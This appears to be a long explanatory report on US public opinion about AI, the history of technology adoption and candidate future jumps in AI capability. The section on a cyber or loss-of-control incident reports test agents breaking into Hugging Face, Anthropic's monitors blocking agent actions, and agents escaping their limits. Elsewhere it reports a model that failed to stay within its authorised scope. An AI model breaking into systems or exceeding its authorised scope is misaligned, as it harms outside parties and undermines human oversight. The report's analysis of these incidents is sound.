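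Roser's comparison, published on 16 November, covers five surveys with random samples. In all five, more Americans are negative about AI than positive. Because the surveys use different questions and methods, this is strong evidence about the level of opinion, but four of them were finished before September and can't capture later changes. The fifth is the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from 9–13 October, in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Half of respondents thought AI was good for them personally. This gap between views of AI's effects on society and on oneself is similar to the gap between fears for the country's jobs and fears for one's own.

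In December, WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026) reported that more than seven in ten voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey were concerned about misleading political material made with AI. More than half thought they had come across AI-made content during the campaign. This poll, too, has no earlier figure for comparison, and voters in three north-eastern states don't represent the whole country.

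These results can't show whether September's small rise in concern, if there was one, has lasted. The next rounds of the Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos questions would be much better evidence than a new poll with a striking number. In spring 2027, a result of 60% or more on Quinnipiac's question would suggest a delayed effect, while 50% to 58% would suggest that opinion has stayed roughly where it was in March 2026.

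### Was the alarm coordinated or overblown?

Some supporters of fast AI development believe Coxon's resignation was part of a coordinated plot. They think the fears are exaggerated and that effective altruists promoted the story to bring about strict global regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and puts a lot of money into AI safety.

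Part of this is true. Coxon sought advice from members of the AI safety community before he went public, and a network of researchers at nonprofits quickly amplified his statements. Some of those nonprofits have funders with links to effective altruism. Coxon replies that he decided to leave on his own and only then asked for advice. He also says he is not a whistleblower, because he thinks he only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private. Hubinger's response supports him on that.

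Organised promotion is normal for any cause, including the well-funded campaign for faster AI, and has no bearing on whether the warning is correct. The claim about regulation is more serious, since large companies can often afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor. But the warning began by accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which would be odd in a plot to help them. It's more plausible that the companies made the best of a warning they hadn't planned.

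Jensen Huang of Nvidia made the more straightforward objection that the claims are wrong. He admired Coxon's courage but questioned his predictions and called forecasts of armageddon irresponsible. The Chinese government dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering". Huang's company sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown, and Coxon's allies have their own causes to promote, so considering either side's motives does little to settle who is right. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is one expert's personal estimate, and Quinnipiac's finding that 73% of respondents were concerned is not evidence about the technology.

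Most Americans already thought AI would do them more harm than good six months before Coxon became publicly known, and the share was no higher three weeks after his post. The polls therefore don't support the narrower version of the complaint, that the campaign frightened the public.

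## How quickly new technology reaches work and daily life

Past technologies are a better guide to how fast AI will spread than polls about AI, because people can distrust a technology and still use it every day. American factories took about four decades to get half their power from electricity. But a telephone company could replace a town's operators with machines in minutes, and in spring 2020 millions of office workers started working from home within weeks.

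### Factories that had to be rebuilt

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) estimates that they took roughly another two decades to reach half. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

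Price was part of the reason. Electricity became much cheaper in real terms only around 1914 to 1917, when large regional power stations were taking over from generators at individual plants. But the factories themselves were the bigger obstacle. In a typical steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The building had to be strong enough to support this equipment, and the machines had to stand near the shafts. Most of these factories still worked well, so replacing them didn't pay.

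Many owners therefore added electric motors to the old layout, with each motor turning a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. This gained them relatively little. Owners gained much more by giving every machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a light single-storey building, and alter one department without stopping the others. *From Shafts to Wires*, a history of the change between 1880 and 1930, likewise concludes that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same capital and labour.

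Manufacturing productivity (output relative to labour and capital) grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. This acceleration came almost 40 years after Edison's power station opened. Electricity's share of factory power rose by less than 30 percentage points in that decade, after rising by more than 45 points in the previous two decades. So the faster growth probably came more from changes in how factories used electricity than from more factories having it.

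By the 1920s, mass immigration from Europe had also ended, and industrial wages were 50–70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to make each worker productive. Investment in new plants was high too. David and Wright think the surge came from this combination, so a forecaster shouldn't treat 40 years as a natural delay for any major technology. A safer conclusion is that years of disappointing productivity figures don't rule out a sharp acceleration later.

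### Telephone exchanges that switched in minutes

At the start of the 1920s, operators at switchboards connected most American telephone calls by hand. AT&T, which ran most of the network, hired almost exclusively young, white, American-born women as operators. About 4% of working women in that group had the job. Because up to 40% of operators left each year, as many as 15% of women in the group born around 1900 may have been operators at some point.

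Over the next two decades, AT&T introduced dial telephones in more than half of its network. Turning the dial sent electrical pulses to switches at the exchange, which connected the call. Each changeover took only a few minutes, but the company needed two or three years beforehand to install the equipment, hand out new telephones and print new directories.

The towns switched at different times, sometimes for no obvious reason. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, didn't switch until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences to measure how the machines affected workers. They found the dates in AT&T's archives and by checking over 26,000 pages of local newspapers. They focused on about 2,800 cities with no more than 100,000 people, because small cities usually switched all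 at once. By 1940, 261 of them had switched.

They also needed to find the same women in the census ten years later. Researchers normally match people by name, which fails for women who changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross instead used family trees that people had built on a genealogy website to follow about 27,000 operators. They compared each operator with other working women of similar age and background in her neighbourhood, to separate the effect of the machines from that of a local slump.

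| Ten years later | Effect of the switch on existing operators |
|---|---|
| Still a telephone operator, all ages | 8 percentage points less likely |
| Still a telephone operator, aged 26 or over at the start | 12–14 points less likely |
| In any work, aged 26 or over at the start | about 7 points less likely |
| In a lower-paying occupation, among those still working | about 10 points more likely |

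Most operators would have left within ten years anyway, so eight points means the switch removed about a third of those who would have stayed. Older operators lost the most, since they were the most likely to have made the job a career. A government survey at the time found a similar pattern among 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had work in other industries, but many had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

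The young women who came after them did much better. The number of young operators in a city fell by 50–80% immediately after the switch, which eliminated about 2% of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women there. Yet the share of later cohorts who had jobs didn't fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, at similar wages, while others took lower-paid jobs serving food. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before, which the researchers take as a sign that employers found new uses for the available workers. They found no evidence of lower wages overall, though wage data from the period are limited. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and where the Great Depression had reduced demand.

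The machines harmed women who already had the job, and the harm was still visible ten years later. It did not show up in the employment rate of young women.

The change was also more abrupt locally than the national figures suggest. Dial telephones made up 32% of AT&T's network in 1930 and 60% in 1940, a rise of about three points a year, and the last exchanges switched only in 1978. But an operator in Lowell saw no change for 14 years after Lawrence switched, and then saw it all at once. Maria sees steps in a smooth curve because she rarely looks, whereas the operator could have looked every day and still seen a step, because the national curve averaged many abrupt local changes.

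### Working from home

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans did about 5% of full workdays at home. Between May and October 2020, they did half of all paid hours at home, according to *Why Working From Home Will Stick* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis). Much of that increase reversed when offices reopened, but the monthly share still ranged from 24.5% to 27.3% between November 2025 and March 2026, and was about 26% in July, according to the *Work from Home Rate* series (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026).

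Barrero, Bloom and colleagues calculate in *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (2026) that the lasting increase equals almost 40 years of growth at the pre-pandemic rate. Their online survey may over-represent people who are comfortable with technology, so 26% could be a little high. Even if the true figure were 20%, the increase would equal more than 25 years of growth at that rate.

The researchers were also fairly good at forecasting where the rate would settle. They asked thousands of workers about their own experiences and their employers' plans. One version of their paper projected that people would work from home on 22% of workdays after the pandemic, and a version with more than 30,000 respondents projected 20%. These projections were four to six points too low. Extending the old trend, which rose by roughly half a point a year, would have given about 8% for 2026. Nobody could have got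 these answers from a survey in 2019, because few employers had plans to report. As with the MATH benchmark, forecasting was much easier just after the jump than just before it.

### What makes adoption sudden

A telephone exchange could switch to automatic dialing in minutes because one company owned the equipment, employed the operators, printed the directories and didn't need its customers' consent. Factory electrification depended on thousands of owners, each with a different building and a different date when replacing it would be profitable.

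A change made by a single decision-maker is abrupt, but not necessarily early. Inventors had built automatic exchanges by the early 1890s, and AT&T began experimenting with them in 1902. AT&T kept its operators for well over another decade because the machines weren't yet better or cheaper. Once they were, the regional companies still chose different dates to switch.

Millions of people had to decide whether to adopt remote work, but the pandemic forced most of them to act at once. In 2019 an employee who wanted to work from home might have missed conversations in the office, annoyed a client who expected a visit and looked lazy to her manager. These problems shrank when everyone else was at home too. In Granovetter's terms, many people had high thresholds, and the pandemic pushed the whole group past them.

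People kept working from home after they were forced to try it, partly because of what they learned. *Evolution of Work From Home* (2023) argues that so many people trying it at once produced information that had been hard or impossible to get before. A firm could already have sent its own staff home for a month, but it couldn't have found out how well that worked when its suppliers and customers were at home too. Many people had better experiences than they had expected. They had also bought the equipment and learned to use it, and working from home carried less stigma than before.

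Neither jump came from a sudden improvement in the technology. A benchmark for video calls would have shown no unusual improvement in March 2020. Someone forecasting AI use therefore has to ask who can make it available, and to how many people at once. The GPT-5 launch was a small example, because one company changed which models millions of people used.

### How far generative AI has spread

More people use generative AI than almost any other new product in history, but they use it for only a small part of their working time, and its effect on company profits is even harder to see.

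OpenAI reported 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025, 800 million that October and 900 million in February 2026. The number doubled in eight months, then grew by an eighth in the next four. The slowdown could be the upper half of an S-shaped adoption curve, or people could have been choosing other companies' chatbots.

In repeated surveys of Americans aged 18 to 64, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that the share using generative AI rose from about 45% in August 2024 to 55% a year later. The share of all work hours spent using it rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025. These figures are now more than a year old and probably too low. Barrero and colleagues find that use has kept rising at work and outside it, and that it is highest among people who work partly at home and lowest among those who are always on site.

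The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until late 2025, it asked about AI in producing goods or services, and about 10% of firms said yes. It then began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure rose to about 18%. The increase came from the new wording, which counted uses the old question might have missed, such as a marketing department using ChatGPT. With the new wording, the figure rose to 22% over the next eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026. At that pace, it would take about 16 months for adoption to rise as much as the figure did when the question changed.

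The Census figure is also lower than the household figures because it counts firms, most of which are small. If a town has 99 shops with five employees each and an insurance company with 505, and only the insurer uses AI, then 1% of the town's firms use it, but about half of its workers have an employer that does. Workers may also use a chatbot without telling anyone, and their employer will then truthfully say that the firm doesn't use AI.

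McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. This measure is crude, since a company whose gain grew from 0.1% of profit to 10% would count the same in both years. McKinsey sells advice on using AI, so it had no obvious reason to play down the benefits.

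### Do AI agents need a new kind of office?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that user counts exaggerate how fast AI is spreading, because opening a free website costs nothing, whereas adopting a personal computer in the 1980s meant buying an expensive machine. Hours of use are a fairer comparison. In their view, the lasting gains come only after organisations change how they work.

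They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One example is a tool American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the developer's tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In real use, it missed two-thirds of cases and gave many false alarms. Hospitals therefore have good reason to test each new system slowly, and they will still need to test more capable models.

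The main counterargument is that companies may not need to change how they work to use AI agents. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies would find weaker AI systems awkward to integrate but could take on a capable enough agent like a new remote employee. It would join the company's chat channels, use its existing software and send finished work to a manager. He thought many companies might wait for such agents, in which case their economic value would arrive in something like a jump.

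Remote work has made firms readier for AI agents than they were in 2019. Americans now do about a quarter of their paid workdays from home, so many firms have already learned to assign tasks and receive the results online. A factory owner in 1900 had to replace a building to get the full benefit of electric motors, but a firm with remote staff already has most of what an agent would need.

But the firm also has to trust the agent's work, and Naam's estimates suggest that agents reached even 80% reliability only on very short tasks. As long as someone has to check everything, the firm needs new procedures and people to carry them out, which is the slow reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Dial telephone equipment was simpler because it did one well-defined job, yet each exchange needed years of preparation, and the telephone company kept experienced operators for long-distance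 and emergency calls.

The dispute therefore depends largely on reliability. If agents remain as unreliable as they were in 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about most work. If agents become reliable enough that nobody needs to check routine tasks, a firm could automate its customer support as abruptly as AT&T automated an exchange, because it controls both the software and the staff. Hospitals and courts would take much longer, since regulators, insurers and professional bodies also influence the decision. Even then, the national figures could show gradual change, as they did for telephones.

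Narayanan and Kapoor would expect McKinsey's flat profit figure, but so would Aschenbrenner if most companies were still waiting for better agents. American manufacturers had also gained little from electricity by 1910.

### Young workers and AI

If employers are already replacing people with AI, entry-level jobs are a likely place to see it first, because a firm can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. The best-known evidence comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford, who use records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compare employment across age groups. Software developers and customer service workers rank among the highest.

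An August 2025 study reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. The August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, puts the gap at 19% but doesn't find a general loss of jobs. Employers may have hired fewer young people in the most exposed occupations, and employment may have grown faster in the others, so the gap doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs.

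The timing is consistent with AI as the cause, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But interest rates also rose sharply that year, and many technology companies were cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic. The Stanford researchers try to account for this by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of cuts that fall equally on all staff. The comparison can't remove the effect of something other than AI that hits junior programmers harder than junior salespeople.

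Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler propose remote work as such a reason. New graduates are plausibly harder to train remotely, so a firm whose experienced staff mostly work from home may prefer to hire people who already know the job. The effects of remote work are difficult to separate from those of AI because the same occupations tend to be exposed to both. Programming, for example, is easy to do from home for much the same reason that it is easy to give to a language model.

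The figures on remote work only partly support this explanation. Workers with a four-year degree did 40.0% of their full workdays at home in 2021, 34.8% in 2023 and 30.8% in the first months of 2026, according to Barrero and colleagues. The employment gap widened between 2025 and 2026 while remote work among graduates declined slightly, which is evidence against remote work alone explaining the gap. But the effect may be delayed, because firms may have taken a few years to notice that their remote juniors were learning slowly. In their 2025 paper, the Stanford researchers still found the employment decline when they excluded occupations that people can do from home. This supports the AI explanation, although the remaining occupations include fewer of the jobs that most people worry about. AI is probably responsible for some of the gap, but nobody has shown how much.

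In a separate analysis, Wu finds no spike in unemployment among graduates. This finding and the Stanford result can both be right. Suppose 15% of young graduates would normally work in the most exposed occupations, and employment there is 19% lower than it would have been. About 3% of young graduates then lack the job they would have had. If two-thirds of them find other work, unemployment rises by about one percentage point. Spread over nearly four years, that is about a quarter of a point a year, which would be hard to see among normal fluctuations. These numbers are invented, apart from the 19%, but they show that a serious problem in some occupations needn't produce a spike in the overall rate. Wu's finding counts strongly against claims that AI has already shut most graduates out of work.

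The telephone operators are a partial guide to what could come next. Dial exchanges also removed a small share of young people's jobs, and the next cohorts found others. But switchboard work was a single occupation, and the typing and secretarial jobs that replaced it were growing fast. AI can do part of the work in many office occupations, including some that a displaced customer service worker might try. The Stanford data also cover less than four years since ChatGPT's release, whereas Feigenbaum and Gross could look up each operator a decade later. Until someone follows up the graduates of 2023 for that long, we won't know whether those who missed out on a first programming job lost a year or two of pay or a whole career.

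## What the next jump might be and what would signal it

At least six developments could plausibly be the next jump. For two of them, AI that does AI research and agents that can work alone for days, forecasters can extrapolate from existing measurements. Forecasting the others depends much more on judgement, especially about how the public would react.

### AI that does AI research

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses that term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

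In its November report, OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded alone in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. People still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), the pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea they named in GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

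Anthropic tries to measure the whole process on one scale with its R&D Automation Index, which uses levels that Epoch AI proposed, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works with no human involvement). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks, and separate Claude evaluators assigned the levels. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, but did none of it fully alone.

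In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the extrapolation rests on two data points, which can fit very different curves. If Claude's share of the research keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 51% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same two points would put it at 92% or more in February 2027. Anthropic's own model also produced the ratings, and the remaining tasks may be the hardest to hand over.

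Leading 26% of the work also speeds up research only modestly. Even if that share took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74).

METR's assessment of Anthropic is better evidence because it measures the results of research. It found that models were improving about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae. On a simple reading, the models would have improved 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. However, the estimate of a doubling is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them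 about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if programmers write code 12 times as fast, their research may speed up by much less because they may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

Some of the speed-up also has an older explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. So a faster trend doesn't by itself show that AI is improving AI.

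Progress would accelerate only if AI sped up research faster than research got harder. If each improvement makes research 20% faster but the next one takes 30% more work, each step takes 1.3 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.08, times as long as the last, and progress slows. If the next improvement takes only 10% more work, each step is about 8% shorter than the last. If the first step took three months, an unlimited number of steps would then fit into three years. That is impossible, so something, such as a shortage of chips, would have to end the acceleration first. These percentages are invented, and nobody outside the AI companies has good enough data to replace them.

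METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If so, the public didn't notice. Automated research would change capability first, probably as a break and not a jump, and would change public perception only once the better models reached products. Readers can check the best public ECI score on Epoch AI's website. A gain of 25 points in 12 months, compared with the recent 15, would be too large to dismiss as noise.

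### Agents that work for days without supervision

Suppose "days" means 24 hours of skilled work, or three working days, at 80% success. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, so reaching 24 hours would take about three more doublings. That would happen in spring 2027 if the horizon doubles every 4.2 months, or around the end of 2027 if it doubles every seven months. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected even an eight-hour horizon to take until 2028 or later.

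Records of real work also suggest a later date. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on research tasks of about 16 minutes. Reaching 24 hours would take six and a half doublings. Even at one doubling every five months, that would take until mid-2029, and task length at 80% success has so far grown much more slowly. For someone wondering how AI will affect their own office, these records deserve more weight than the benchmark because they come from real work.

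Use could still jump while reliability rises gradually. A firm should stop checking an agent's work when

(chance of a mistake) × (cost of missing it) < cost of checking

If checking an agent's work takes an hour and fixing a missed mistake takes 20, a firm should keep checking until the agent fails less than 5% of the time. An improvement in the agent's success rate from 94% to 96% would then let the firm stop checking, though it would look tiny on a chart. Firms with similar checking and repair times would reach that point at about the same time. They have not reached it yet. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

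Capability would therefore rise steadily before use jumped, and office workers would probably change their minds about AI quickly. The signal is an OpenAI report of 80% success on tasks that take a person four to eight hours, up from 35% in October. The same result from an outside tester would be more convincing.

### A damaging cyber or loss-of-control incident

AI systems can already do much of what such an incident would require. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The break-in didn't interrupt most people's lives, but it did affect OpenAI, whose documented research effort on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, with most of the acceleration after the incident.

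Even a very low failure rate leaves many chances for something to go wrong. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions its agents made in August and found that live monitoring had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. Each week, a second system flags about 100,000 conversations after they happen, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. Many of the blocked actions were presumably harmless, but we can't tell from these figures how many dangerous ones the monitoring missed.

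The date is a matter of judgement, because there is no long record of comparable incidents from which to calculate a rate, but a forecaster can at least make the guess explicit. If agents break out of their limits ten times a year, and each escape has a 3% chance of causing serious public harm, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. If companies run ten times as many agents and escapes increase in proportion, the chance rises to 95%. More use can therefore make a harmful incident much more likely even if the models don't improve.

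The jump would be mainly in perception. It would fit Birkland's description of a focusing event, and after September campaigners have proposals ready. The signal would be an official inquiry blaming AI agents for an outage that shut hospitals, banks or shops for at least a day. A company's admission that an agent misbehaved in a test is no longer as newsworthy.

### Layoffs openly blamed on AI

The best employment data so far show a gap for young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but no general loss of jobs. Even so, employers could suddenly start attributing many more job cuts to AI. Suppose firms announce 100,000 job cuts a month, AI contributes to 10,000 of them, and managers admit this for 2,000. If managers began admitting it for all 10,000, the number of cuts publicly blamed on AI would increase fivefold without any additional job losses.

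Managers have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's role in job cuts. Blaming AI makes a shrinking company sound modern to investors, but after the backlash of 2026 it may also attract protesters and politicians. Each large employer that blames AI without serious consequences makes it easier for the next to do the same, as in a threshold model. A recession would give many firms a reason to cut jobs at the same time, and some would probably find they could manage without rehiring.

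Internal polls at OpenAI suggest how other employers might come to weigh AI against staff. When the company asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. In another internal poll, Infobae reports, 27 of 28 respondents preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer assisted by a model from 2024. The questions were hypothetical, the respondents build AI for a living, and OpenAI was hiring more safety researchers. A manager at an insurance company who gave the same answer would have a much more direct reason to act on it.

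Job cuts that employers attribute to AI could cause a jump in public perception, though this forecast rests almost entirely on judgement. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm, publishes monthly counts of announced job cuts and the reasons employers give. If employers cited AI for more than half of all cuts over three months, that would be a clear signal that their public explanations had changed, though it wouldn't show that those explanations were true.

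### A scientific result the public recognises

In mathematics, AI has already produced results that would have made a human mathematician famous, and most people carried on as before. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the proof shows that under them a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic the same day turned attention to fears that AI could destroy humanity, which pushed the result out of the news within hours, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

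Mathematicians also had objections. OpenAI had published its solution both as a paper and as code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two didn't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs. The Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" but promised an unhurried review. OpenAI's later claim about a second prize problem, on Yang–Mills theory in physics, is harder to assess because the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists studies it.

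The strongest case came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how far the number of primes can differ from its estimated value. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Code can pass a computer check and still prove the wrong statement, so the Lean community used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the standard version, then ran several programs to check the proof itself. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the result a day after its release. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the check on university computers and found no errors in the 175,187 files.

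No human yet fully understands the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, still relies on 13 statements that it doesn't prove. James Maynard, a leading number theorist at Oxford, was "super excited" that the problem had been solved but found the way it was solved "slightly unsatisfying", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

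These results look like a jump in capability, although famous problems are solved too rarely to establish a trend for comparison. The results are also no longer isolated. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, in The Indian Express, reports that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The Navier–Stokes proof, by contrast, had used about 10,000 agents.

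The missing part is public recognition, which a forecaster can predict only by judgement. The Clay prize will come too late to be a useful signal. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that a solution must have been in print for at least two years before the institute will consider it, which rules out an award for the Riemann proof before the end of 2028. People are more likely to notice a medicine. A good signal would be a regulator approving a treatment for a common disease, if the developers give AI the main credit for discovering the treatment. Drugs spend years in human trials before approval, so a reader who follows the trials should get plenty of warning.

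### General-purpose robots

Robotics has no measure as widely used as the time horizon or the ECI, so it is hard to say how far today's robots are from doing ordinary housework. Jensen Huang predicted in January 2026 that robotics' ChatGPT moment was "nearly here", but his prediction is too vague to help.

Demonstrations are poor evidence of capability because a hidden person may be doing the difficult part. When 1X, a robot maker, began taking orders for its NEO home robot in October 2025, it planned to have remote operators guide the machine through chores it hadn't learned. A forecaster who counted those chores as the robot's own work would badly overestimate what it can do.

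Factories also limit how abruptly robots can spread. Suppose manufacturers build 100,000 capable household robots in the first year and double production every year. They would pass a total of ten million only in the seventh year, still fewer than one for every ten American households. A software update could cause a more sudden jump by making robots already in use much better. Public perception could change before either happens, since one convincing robot that many people had seen for themselves could be enough.

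Household robots could bring a jump in both capability and perception, but the date is almost pure guesswork. The signal would be an independent review in which a robot on general sale clears a kitchen and does the laundry in a house it has never been in, with no remote operator.

### What could delay a jump or hide it

Companies paused training several times in 2026. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in the summer, and in late September it announced a broader pause covering its most capable models when they used tools. GPT-6.2 Astra still came out less than eight weeks later, so either the pause was short or most of the training was already complete. At 15 ECI points a year, even a full eight-week stop would set a company back only about 2.3 points. That is little more than the scatter between individual models, so a forecaster watching public scores would probably miss it.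 Amodei's call for a slowdown came during the 11 weeks in which METR was studying how much faster Anthropic had become.

Withholding a finished model is different, because research can continue while the public sees nothing. The size of the next public step is roughly

step = yearly progress × years since the last release

Suppose a company's models improve by 15 points a year and it releases one every four months. Its customers see steps of 5 points. If it withholds two models and releases the third, they see one step of 15 points, even though the company's rate of progress hasn't changed. If the company also progresses at 1.9 times the old rate during that year, the step is 28 points, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

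OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. GPT-6.2 came 76 days after GPT-6. At the recent pace, that is only about three points of improvement, so skipping the release between them made little difference. A longer delay could matter much more, but mainly if every leading company held back. If a rival releases something similar in the meantime, the public gets the improvement in two smaller steps. A company may also disable dangerous abilities before a release, in which case the public never gets part of the improvement.

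Models that stay inside companies are the hardest to track. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and these account for much of the acceleration METR found. Companies can also give their own staff far more computing power than a customer could afford, so the same model may achieve more inside the company than outside. Still, hidden models leave evidence. The public learned something from OpenAI's 722 manuscripts about a model nobody outside the company could use, and anyone who read the news that week had reason to expect better products later.

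Supply could be a firmer limit. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, at list prices, up 62% in a month. If that growth continued for a year, the median researcher would be using about $780,000 a day, so either the growth must slow or the price must fall sharply. A shortage of chips can also slow a research loop directly. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to run, agents that did everything else instantly would only double its speed.

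METR saw no significant shortage of chips, data or new methods that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, since its view changed several times during the assessment. Electricity and planning permission probably matter more after that. Large data centres take a long time to build, so the local votes against them in November are more likely to slow the models of 2028 than those of 2027. When a big site opens, it adds a lot of computing power at once, which may contribute to a jump.

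Of the six candidates, only automated research and long-running agents have dates based on a measured trend, and much of the data comes from the companies themselves. AI has a strong recent record in mathematics, but forecasters can't use that record to predict when the public will care. They can measure the cyber abilities behind a serious incident, but they have to estimate the date of the incident by judgement, as they do for layoffs and robots.

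| Candidate | Latest state | Dated forecast | Where the jump would appear | Basis for the date | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that does AI research | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research work (August 2026) | Nearly all of it by the end of 2027 (Todd); automated researcher by March 2028 (OpenAI) | Capability, then perception | Measured trend, mostly from companies | Best public ECI score gains 25 points in 12 months |
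| Agents that work for days | 80% horizon of about 3 hours on METR's benchmark, 16 minutes on OpenAI's own tasks | Eight hours in 2028 (superforecasters) or 2030 (experts) | Use and perception, after a steady gain in capability | Measured trend, but the two records conflict | OpenAI reports 80% success on tasks of four to eight hours |
| Damaging incident | Agents have broken into outside systems during tests | No reliable date | Perception | Judgement | Official inquiry blames AI agents for a day-long outage of hospitals, banks or shops |
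| Layoffs blamed on AI | Fewer young workers in exposed occupations, no general job loss | No reliable date | Perception | Judgement | Employers blame AI for over half of announced US job cuts for three months |
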